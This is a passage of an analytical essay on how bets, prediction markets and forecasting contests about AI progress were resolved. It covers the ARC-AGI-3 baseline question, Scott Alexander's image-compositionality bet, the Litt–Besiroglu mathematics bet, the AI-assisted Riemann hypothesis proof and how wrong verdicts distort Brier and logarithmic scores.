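Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* is much less clear. It requires at least one model to match or beat the human baseline, "as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". The price was 16% in May 2026. One trader noted that the baseline was "literally 100%", and another sold 770 mana of no after the organisers updated the human data. The terms name no harness and do not define the baseline, so at least four readings are possible:

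- A score of 100% with the Standard harness: no model had come close by early December, since the best score was 81.2%.
- A score of 100% with either harness: GPT-6 Astra narrowly missed it in September with 99.95%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November.
- Fewer actions than the human baseline: ARC Prize said in September that GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the baseline, because it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels.
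- A better score than the average person: OpenAI estimated that human testers averaged 48% on the public games, and GPT-6 Astra scored above that on the semi-private games with either harness.

The average is well below 100% because many testers did not complete every level or needed more actions than the median. The average is a natural reading of "human scores", but it fits the terms badly because it was estimated by OpenAI, while the benchmark's creators published the other figures. The creators' president, Greg Kamradt, also wrote on OpenAI's launch page that GPT-6 Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

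"Yes" is the better verdict because the terms require one model and leave the evaluation to the organisers, who have reported a score of 100% and have not treated the adapter as a breach of their rules. A trader who bought "no" in the spring could fairly object that ARC Prize then published only scores from the common harness, so nobody had reason to expect another column of scores. The market's creator could have avoided the problem by specifying the harness in use when the market opened, or by stating that any score on the organisers' leaderboard would count.

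## Bets and prizes that depend on a judge: image prompts and research mathematics

A computer can mark an ARC-AGI puzzle, but it is much harder to check whether a picture matches its description in every detail, or whether a paper ranks with the best of its year. Bets on such questions usually name a judge, so the result depends on how that person interprets the terms.

### Five pictures for $100

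Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet of this kind in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's newly released image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality. Alexander expected a few months of ordinary progress to fix the problem. Vitor thought it arose because the generator lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it might be as hard as building human-level AI.

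The two men agreed on five prompts, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints in full:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
- Oil painting: a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat.
- Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
- 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
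- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image model either of them could access, with Alexander choosing the model. It would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

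The demand for complete accuracy made the bet harder for Alexander, but the ten tries made it much easier. If a model gets every detail right in one image out of ten, its chance of at least one correct image for a given prompt is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and its chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is about 77%. A model that usually failed could therefore win Alexander the bet, although Vitor had doubted that anyone would truly solve the problem.

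### A victory claimed after three months

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won. He had persuaded a Google employee to run the prompts on two unreleased Google models, Imagen and PARTI. By his count in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Imagen passed three prompts (the cat, the llama and the farmer). PARTI passed two and got a third right in its 11th image, one over the limit.

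Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He admitted that this was not in the original bet. He also excused the farmer picture, which showed a robot in a little hat, by saying that a robot was harder to make recognisable as a farmer.

Many commenters thought the pictures were not good enough. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had ten of its workers judge each image. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The workers split evenly over the llama, because some thought the bell was a globe or that the robot was holding it. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed and that the bet should stay open.

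Even without the robot problem, these workers would have failed the farmer picture because they did not think the robot was inside a cathedral. But when Surge AI separately asked people to compare Imagen with DALL-E 2, one of them saw a red basketball in a cathedral in one of Imagen's pictures. A sympathetic judge who also accepted the llama and overlooked the farmer picture's faults could just about have reached three.

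Alexander may also have seen details in the pictures because he knew they were supposed to be there. Surge AI showed some of the images to people who did not know the prompts and asked them to guess. Nobody mentioned a cathedral or said the bell was on the llama's tail. The outside judges had a disadvantage too, since Alexander published only four of the ten images for each prompt. Alexander said in *Open Thread 242* that the other six did not change much.

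The terms gave a simpler reason to reject the claim, since they set a test on 1 June 2025 and did not allow an earlier win. The timing would hardly have mattered if Imagen had clearly passed, because Alexander could have chosen it, or something better, on that date. But Imagen had not clearly passed, and he withdrew the claim on Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* page on 8 October 2022.

### Predicting Edwin Chen

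Chen had no role in the original bet, but his opinion now mattered to other people's forecasts. In December 2022 a question opened on whether an image model would win the bet during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance at 90%. Alexander later wrote that prediction markets had put it at 62%, perhaps using a figure from another site or an earlier date.

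The question resolved to no. In January 2024 Surge AI graded pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. DALL-E 3 did better, but passed only the cat and farmer prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures were correct, but only two of its ten farmer pictures were, mainly because of errors in the colour of the ball. One of the astronaut pictures showed a fox with lipstick, but Alexander wrote that the astronaut "wasn't exactly holding it".

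If Chen had accepted that picture, DALL-E 3 would have passed three prompts and the question would have resolved to yes. Forecasters had to predict how strictly Chen would read the word "holding" as well as how much the models would improve. Someone who was 90% sure that a model would satisfy most viewers, but only 70% sure that Chen would then agree, should have forecast 63%. Surge AI had published its workers' votes and reasons in 2022, so forecasters had some evidence that the company would be strict. Several traders were still outraged, and one insulted Chen.

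### The settlement in 2025

By December 2024 a newer version of Imagen had probably met the terms of the bet. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, credited it with four of the five prompts. Alexander gave what appear to be the same pictures three, because he could not see lipstick on the fox. Either score would have met the pass mark, even with only four images per prompt instead of ten. Alexander could not reach Chen for his opinion and decided to wait for the agreed date.

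On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on ChatGPT 4o, and Alexander counted all five as correct on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The basketball was still not plainly red, but Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Surge AI's workers had been stricter about orange basketballs, but that standard would not have changed the result, because 4o would have passed with four or even three prompts correct.

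Vitor conceded but complained, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, that Alexander had slightly changed the terms to suit the models, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander apologised and said Vitor was right. Alexander's victory post had said "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people, but his apology and his 2022 remark that robots were not in the original bet suggest that Vitor had not agreed.

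Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had long argued that such models lack compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won the specific bet, but denied that this settled the larger problem. He also suggested that the models might have learned from the bet's prompts, which had been public for three years. Alexander replied that 4o could handle new prompts of about the same difficulty.

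That reply answers the worry about memorised prompts, but Alexander himself had supplied evidence for Marcus's main point. He had asked 4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth, and the model could not get it quite right. Gwern only had to decide whether the five agreed pictures were correct, a far easier question than whether AI had mastered compositionality.

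### Litt and Besiroglu on research papers

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. The judge in this bet was Litt himself. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, posted the terms on Manifold:

- Quality: the best AI models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 issues of *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field.
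- Autonomy: the AI gets no detailed guidance relevant to the research.
- Compute cap: $100,000 per paper for running the AI, with no adjustment for inflation.

Litt described the bet differently in February 2026. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he said the papers had to be comparable to "the best few papers published in 2025", at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He did not mention number theory or *Annals*. One Manifold trader said the journal publishes around 40 papers a year, so "the best few" would be a higher standard. The two cost conditions are similar, because Litt had explained on Manifold that $100,000 was roughly what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper.

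Litt gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds, risking three dollars for each dollar he could win. He would break even if AI had a 25% chance of success, so he presumably thought the chance was lower. Less than a year later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." The price of yes on Manifold was 56% in a December 2025 copy of Besiroglu's market and 63% in April 2026.

Litt also said in 2026 that AI had done better than he expected in a test called First Proof. Its organisers took ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's. A lemma is usually only a small part of a paper, so Litt could face harder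 decisions in 2030.

Traders asked on Manifold whether one good paper would be enough. Besiroglu first replied with ChatGPT's reading of his own terms, which annoyed the person who had asked. Litt then explained that he understood the bet to be about a repeatable capability, as a stand-in for whether the best models outperformed top mathematicians at research. But he thought traders should expect a yes if an AI autonomously did something on the scale of proving the Riemann hypothesis. One trader told Litt that he was wrong about the criteria, and another pointed out that Litt was the judge.

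The compute cap raised a similar question about whether to count the failed attempts an AI might make before producing a good paper. One person replying on Manifold interpreted the $100,000 as a limit on the expected cost per success, subject to Besiroglu's agreement. Under that interpretation, an AI that spends $20,000 per attempt would meet the cap if it succeeded one time in four ($80,000 per good paper) but exceed it if it succeeded one time in ten ($200,000).

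A judge can also look beyond formal signs of quality. If the terms had required only that a journal accept the paper, an AI could have won with work that convinced referees but contained little new. Besiroglu clarified that the AI had to do novel research, not just write something that could pass for it. Litt can check this by reading the paper, but he would find it much harder to check whether people had helped. One trader would have bet on no but was wary because companies have a strong financial reason to present guided work as autonomous.

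Litt stands to lose money if he rules yes, so Besiroglu has to trust him. Litt reduced this problem by announcing that he meant to give Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear, for example if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. Traders can estimate what this promise is worth. Suppose they see a 55% chance of a clear yes, a 30% chance of a clear no and a 15% chance of an unclear case. Yes is then worth 70 cents on the dollar, but it would be worth only 55 if Litt intended to decide unclear cases in his own favour. Christiano's plan to settle doubtful cases at a probability would have given a value in between.

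### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Litt's example of an exceptional achievement. He had found the proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

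The mathematics easily meets the standard Litt had in mind, but it is less clear that Claude worked autonomously. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Alpöge saying that he guided the approach until Claude moved far ahead of him near the end. Besiroglu's terms exclude detailed guidance on the research, so the proof alone probably does not settle the bet. It is still strong evidence that Litt was right to expect to lose, since AI has more than three years left to do such work unaided.

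The same proof could also lead to a $1 million Millennium Prize. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered one for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require more than a correct proof (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022). The table compares these requirements with the situation two weeks after Alpöge's announcement.

| Condition | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
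| The solution satisfactorily answers the problem | Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct |
| A qualifying outlet has published it | Apparently not met |
| At least two years have passed since publication | Not met |
| The global mathematics community generally accepts it, in Clay's sole judgement | Clay had not said that it did |

A machine-checked proof therefore immediately meets only the condition about the answer itself, and Clay makes the final decision even on that. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reported that Alpöge had posted the Lean code on his personal website instead of publishing a research paper. A personal website is unlikely to count as a qualifying outlet. If it does not, the two-year wait had not begun, and Clay could not award the prize before December 2028.

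The general acceptance condition is the most open to argument. Mathematicians could accept the result immediately because they trust Lean, without understanding why the hypothesis is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and did not question the proof. But it said the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. Clay acknowledged that it had written the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but it considered their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" still valid.

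The Clay Mathematics Institute was interpreting its rules according to their purpose. The rule requires acceptance, and according to the statement, that acceptance should come from understanding. This is a reasonable interpretation for a body that offered the prizes to deepen human understanding of mathematics, but a bettor who had read only the three short conditions on its rules page could have missed it. Daniel Selsam had a similar worry about unreadable proofs when he drafted the IMO Grand Challenge.

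People may come to understand the proof sooner than its original length suggests. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November. That version is less than a two-hundredth as long as the first. Clay has not announced a decision about the prize or said how it would divide the credit between a mathematician and an AI system.

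A prediction market's choice of resolution source could therefore change the answer by years. A market on whether the hypothesis would have a proof by the end of 2026 could rely on Lean's check and resolve to yes. One on whether Clay would award the prize by the end of 2027 should resolve to no, however good the proof is. A market on whether "an AI" would prove the hypothesis would also need a rule about human help, because Alpöge and Claude worked together. It is not known whether traders have disputed a market of this last kind.

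### What a judge adds and costs

The best reason to name a judge is that nobody can foresee every case. In 2022 Alexander and Vitor had no reason to write a rule about a red ball in a picture with a yellow tint, and Litt could not list every achievement that would be impressive enough to count on its own. A judge who knows the purpose of a bet can deal with these cases sensibly. Without a judge, the bettors might have to renegotiate when one of them is already winning.

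Dependence on a judge mainly disadvantages people who are not close to that judge. Litt and Besiroglu can discuss an unclear paper with each other, but a Manifold trader has to guess what they will conclude. Guessing is especially difficult with Clay, which does not accept solutions sent to it directly, gives no advice beyond the written rules, and owes no explanation to people whose solutions it evaluates. If Clay refused one machine-checked proof without explanation, forecasters would learn little about how it might treat the next one.

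A panel of judges depends less on one person's taste. If half of all reasonable viewers would accept the llama picture, a single judge is as likely to reject it as to accept it, while a panel's vote at least shows that the case is close. But panels cost more, and they do not help if the bettors disagree about what the words mean. When Surge AI's workers compared the two models' pictures of the cat, some of them noticed that the prompt could also describe a man in a top hat looking at a cat.

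The judge also has to be available when a ruling is needed. Alexander could not reach Chen in 2024, but Gwern was still willing to rule in 2025. The terms for Litt's bet don't name a substitute judge, even though he will not have to give a verdict until 2030.

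## Forecasting contests and expert panels: how errors were measured

Litt and Besiroglu's bet will have one outcome, in 2030. Forecasting contests and expert panels collect numerical forecasts from many people on several questions, so researchers can measure how far a group was from the result and whether it was too high or too low. These measurements also depend on the resolution criteria, which can make an error larger or smaller and sometimes turn a forecast that was too low into one that was too high.

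### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accuracy. Two of the tests were MATH, which consists of school competition problems that require a written answer, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two covered video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the model.

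| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the score.

Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* quotes the rules for MATH, which were fairly permissive. Developers could train a model in any way that did not use the test questions, and the model could write out its working before answering. Developers did not have to release the model, but they had to report its score by the deadline in a published paper or through a company's official channel. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases. When he later added his own forecasts, he admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to be both forecaster and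 resolver.

The 2022 forecast for MATH would still have been too low under stricter rules on method. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google language model that used no calculator or other external tool, according to Google Research's *Minerva*. The model generated many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer, which raised its score by almost 17 points. Without that step, it would have scored about 33%, still more than twice the forecast.

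The deadline affected the measured error far more. Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, which Steinhardt understood to be a coincidence. If Google had published it a day later, the record at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Steinhardt later called Minerva a July result, in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023).

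A one-day delay would have helped only the first year's forecast. In 2021 the same forecasters also predicted 21% for June 2023 and 52% for June 2025. The record was 69.6% in June 2023, and Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Both forecasts were more than 40 points too low, and no plausible reading of the terms would close those gaps.

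The way the contest was run could also have hurt the forecasts. The average payout was only about $80 per test over four years, and Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own predictions, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider range would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he thought this very unlikely for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without this limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

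### The second year and a disqualified score

Before the June 2023 deadline, OpenAI researchers reported 69.6% on MATH with a version of GPT-4. The same paper described a better way to choose among the model's solutions, which raised the score by about ten points. Steinhardt did not count the higher score because the method had used training data that the rules excluded. The table compares four forecasts for June 2023 with the score he accepted and the one he rejected.

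| Median forecast of the MATH score | Against 69.6% | Against about 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021: 21% | 49 points too low | 59 points too low |
| Hypermind, July 2022: 64.1% | 6 points too low | 16 points too low |
| Steinhardt, July 2022: 73% | 3 points too high | 7 points too low |
| Metaculus, July 2022: 74% | 4 points too high | 6 points too low |

The 2021 forecast is badly wrong with either score. Whether Steinhardt and Metaculus expected too much progress or too little depends on whether the rule on training data is applied. Steinhardt was right to apply it, since a model that has trained on test material may be remembering answers. But the small overestimate in the 69.6% column is poor evidence that these forecasters were too optimistic about AI.

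On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt had predicted 82% and Hypermind's forecasters 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%, and Hypermind accepted forecasts for another month. The MMLU rules excluded models trained specifically on the test's data, and OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained GPT-4. If GPT-4 is excluded for that reason, Hypermind's forecast was still too low, but by 2.7 points instead of 13.9, because Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%.

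One participant wrote that they had not forecast on the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Other forecasters were partly predicting a result that already existed, as people had done with AlphaGo's secret match against Fan Hui.

The rules quoted in Steinhardt's post did not mention tools. In August 2023, after the second deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a score could count in later years. One, who had evidently helped create the test, said a comment on an older Metaculus question had ruled out calculators in early 2022. Many competition problems become much easier if a program can try a thousand possible answers, and the people who supplied the human scores had worked without calculators. Another reader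 found nothing in the text of the newer question that forbade calculators.

Excluding tools makes sense if the aim is to compare models with students. But Steinhardt, who resolved the question, had listed calculators among the likely improvements when he made his own forecast, and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if at least one company published a paper on mathematics. He had therefore considered a method possible that one of the test's creators thought the rules forbade. When the 84.3% result appeared, this disagreement made a difference of almost 15 points, several times the error in Steinhardt's forecast.

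Later accounts have oversimplified the contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments) both underestimated progress, and that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. In the first year, however, Steinhardt had no registered forecasts from AI researchers, only his impressions from conversations. The experts who did well in the second year had given formal forecasts in a different project. He suggested that they might have been unusually well informed or have thought harder because they had to write down a number, and neither explanation would mean that researchers had learned from their mistakes.

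### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked through four stages over four months, first alone and then in teams, with prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. Their forecasts were final on 31 October 2022.

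By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
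| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' 8.6% for an olympiad gold is close to the 8% that Paul Christiano had published in February 2022.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* paraphrases the olympiad question as "when will AI first win an IMO gold medal?" The institute counted the July 2025 scores as meeting this criterion, which is the natural reading of a question about what AI can do. A stricter reading could require an official medal or, like one of Metaculus' questions, an open-source system.

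Either requirement would have made the answer no and the superforecasters' 2.3% the better forecast. But the experts still lead on AI when this question is excluded. On the remaining questions, the superforecasters gave the results an average probability of 12.2%, and the experts gave them 30.0%.

All four results depended on rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent tests. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would probably have been wrong on all four. The number of AI experts was also small. On two other questions, about the arrival of advanced AI, Hadshar counts nine experts on one and five on the other. If the olympiad question drew similar numbers, replacing one or two experts could have noticeably changed the group's figure.

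The 2.3% may also be more precise than anything the forecasters wrote down. On the advanced AI question, they gave years for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, not a probability for each year. If the olympiad question used the same format, the institute had to fit a curve through those years. A forecaster whose 5th percentile was 2027 had given less than 5% to a gold by 2025, but the fitted curve determines whether that becomes 2% or 4%.

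The first-stage forecasts on MATH contain an error unrelated to question wording. Superforecasters put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, and the record passed that a year early. Many had apparently not accounted for Minerva, since Google published it close to that stage's deadline. They had raised their forecasts by the final stage, and one participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

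Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate, weapons and disease, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither group underestimated technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Simple rules that assumed no change, or extended the existing trend, did better than the typical individual, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

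### Researchers' dates for milestones

Surveys of AI researchers cover many more milestones, but nobody has to decide on a fixed day whether AI has met them. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, and her colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach a series of milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the answers with events and found only one outside the researchers' 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. The article especially praised their prediction that AI would write high-school history essays by 2023.

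Scoring a survey by whether its intervals contain the right year is generous. An interval that covers decades can contain the right year and still be uninformative, and a milestone that has not been reached cannot count as a miss until the interval has ended. The scorer also has to decide what grade an essay needs, or which human players the program must beat. One of the 2016 milestones was to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, but after far more practice, so a scorer who forgot the restriction would have marked the milestone as met before the survey began.

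Asterisk initially admired the first group's forecasts, but treated a second survey in 2022 as a reason to doubt that the group had known so much. The Angry Birds forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading, because AI had not beaten the best players. The successes are harder to count, since a stricter scorer could reject some.

The wording of a milestone can move researchers' answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone should not come later than the first. If machines reached both in 2080, the survey's first date would be 33 years too early and its second 36 years too late.

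### Questions left out of the score

A panel's measured accuracy also depends on which questions are counted. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, studied Metaculus' forecasts on 111 AI questions from 2019. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. The other 42 include any questions that were unclear or not yet due, so that number does not measure how often the wording failed. Leaving out unclear questions is reasonable, because a forecast can't be scored without an answer. But if disputes are most likely when AI has nearly reached a milestone, this will exclude many of the cases closest to the threshold.

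The main analysis used the forecasts at the moment each question closed, when people may already have known most of the answer. For example, the Metaculus question about MATH had a final median of 95% and resolved at 94.8%, but it stayed open until the day it resolved. Its final median gives almost no information about what people expected when the question opened in December 2021.

A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, summarised by Open Philanthropy, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Steinhardt's contest and the tournament mostly found the opposite. These findings do not contradict each other, because the earlier analysis used different questions and came before the large jumps on MATH and MMLU. However, they make it unsafe to apply a correction from one set of benchmarks to all AI forecasts.

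Some questions resolve late. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) extended Steinhardt's questions to 2025. It closed at the end of June 2025 and was due to resolve on 29 August, but was still unresolved in October. By then the 2021 forecast of 52% was clearly far too low, but measuring the error of forecasts such as 93% or 97% still required an exact score, which could depend on whether results obtained with tools counted.

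More recent surveys have tried to check forecasts within a year. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast developments during 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, notes that the survey helps track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities. A survey built for that purpose can test one theory of how AI will develop, but its average error should not be taken to represent the error of AI forecasts in general.

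The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For the fifth round, published on 23 February 2026, it asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Still, anyone who later scores this panel should use the question and answers in the full report, because the summary may introduce errors that the forecasters didn't make.

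Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts for the year that the blog's author had published in January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. The author also decided that AI had disproved a second prediction, that it would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but this proved more ambiguous on closer inspection. A journal can take many months to review a paper, so a resolver who waits for an acceptance may reach a different verdict from one who asks experts whether the work is good enough.

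## How a disputed verdict changes an accuracy score

A scoring rule compares a forecast with the recorded verdict, so a wrong verdict penalises forecasters who were right and rewards those who were wrong. A verdict can be wrong because the resolver misread the evidence, or because the resolver correctly applied written terms that don't match what people wanted to know. In the second case, the traders have no grounds for complaint, but the record still misleads anyone who uses it to judge forecasts of AI progress.

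### The Brier score

Let d be the distance between a forecast and what really happened. A forecast of 90% has d = 0.1 if the event happened and d = 0.9 if it did not. With a correct verdict the Brier score is d². A wrong verdict turns the distance into 1 − d. If the verdict has a probability e of being wrong, the expected score is

(1 − e) × d² + e × (1 − d)² = d² + e(1 − 2d)

With e = 0.1, a good forecaster's expected score (d = 0.1) rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and a bad one's (d = 0.9) falls from 0.81 to 0.73. The gap between them shrinks from 0.80 to 0.64. The good forecaster now scores the same as someone who always gives the right outcome 70% and always receives correct verdicts.

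### The logarithmic score

The same reasoning gives an expected logarithmic score of (1 − e) × ln(1 − d) + e × ln d. The table shows both expected scores for e = 0.1. Lower Brier scores are better, as are logarithmic scores closer to zero.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier, correct verdicts | Brier, 10% wrong | Logarithmic, correct verdicts | Logarithmic, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
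| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.098 | −0.010 | −0.470 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.090 | −0.105 | −0.325 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.730 | −2.303 | −2.083 |

The forecaster who says 99% scores better than the one who says 90% when every verdict is correct. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, the forecaster who says 90% scores better under both rules, and by a wider margin under the logarithmic score.

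When forecasters have short records, one wrong verdict can change who ranks first. Suppose two people forecast 20 events that all happen, one always at 99% and the other always at 90%. Their total logarithmic scores should be −0.20 and −2.11. If the resolver wrongly records one event as a "no", the totals become −4.80 and −4.30, and the better forecaster falls to second place. That verdict accounts for 96% of the better forecaster's penalty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the better forecaster stays narrowly ahead, at 0.049 to 0.050.

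The scoring rules are still proper, but they now reward an honest probability for the verdict instead of the event. A forecaster who puts an event at 99% and expects one verdict in ten to be wrong should report 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 89%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calculates the benefit of a simpler precaution, which is never to forecast below t or above 1 − t. In its model, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share e of verdicts is wrong. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an average logarithmic penalty of ½ + e. The best limit is t = 2e / (1 + 2e). If 5% of verdicts are wrong, keeping forecasts between 9% and 91% reduces the penalty from 0.550 to 0.545. The gain is small because few questions in the model are close to certain. It would be larger for a set of questions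 with mostly obvious answers.

### How often verdicts are wrong

An error rate of 10% is an overestimate for ordinary questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents resolve 1,499 questions on politics, economics and other current affairs, and paid an experienced forecaster to check 100 of the verdicts. The forecaster found two wrong answers and two questions the agents should have annulled. The researchers used these results to estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. *CruxBench* (2026) reports 96.9% accuracy for its automatic resolver, and notes that errors add noise to a measurement but bias it only if they are systematic.

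Formal disputes are rarer. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed outcomes on Polymarket, or about 1%. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found at least one dispute in 0.31% of the markets whose history they could check. These figures are a rough guide to e, because a disputed proposal may have been right and traders may not dispute a wrong one.

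Markets also differ widely from the average. The disputed markets carried 8.6% of the trading volume in Mahrous and Di Pietro's subset. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, and markets with no identifiable resolution source had about five times the odds of those that relied on a mechanical data feed. These are correlations, and a subject that is hard to define may produce both difficult wording and disputes. Still, they suggest that a question about an AI milestone, with several technical conditions and no data feed, is more likely to be disputed than the average market.

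### Which way the errors lean

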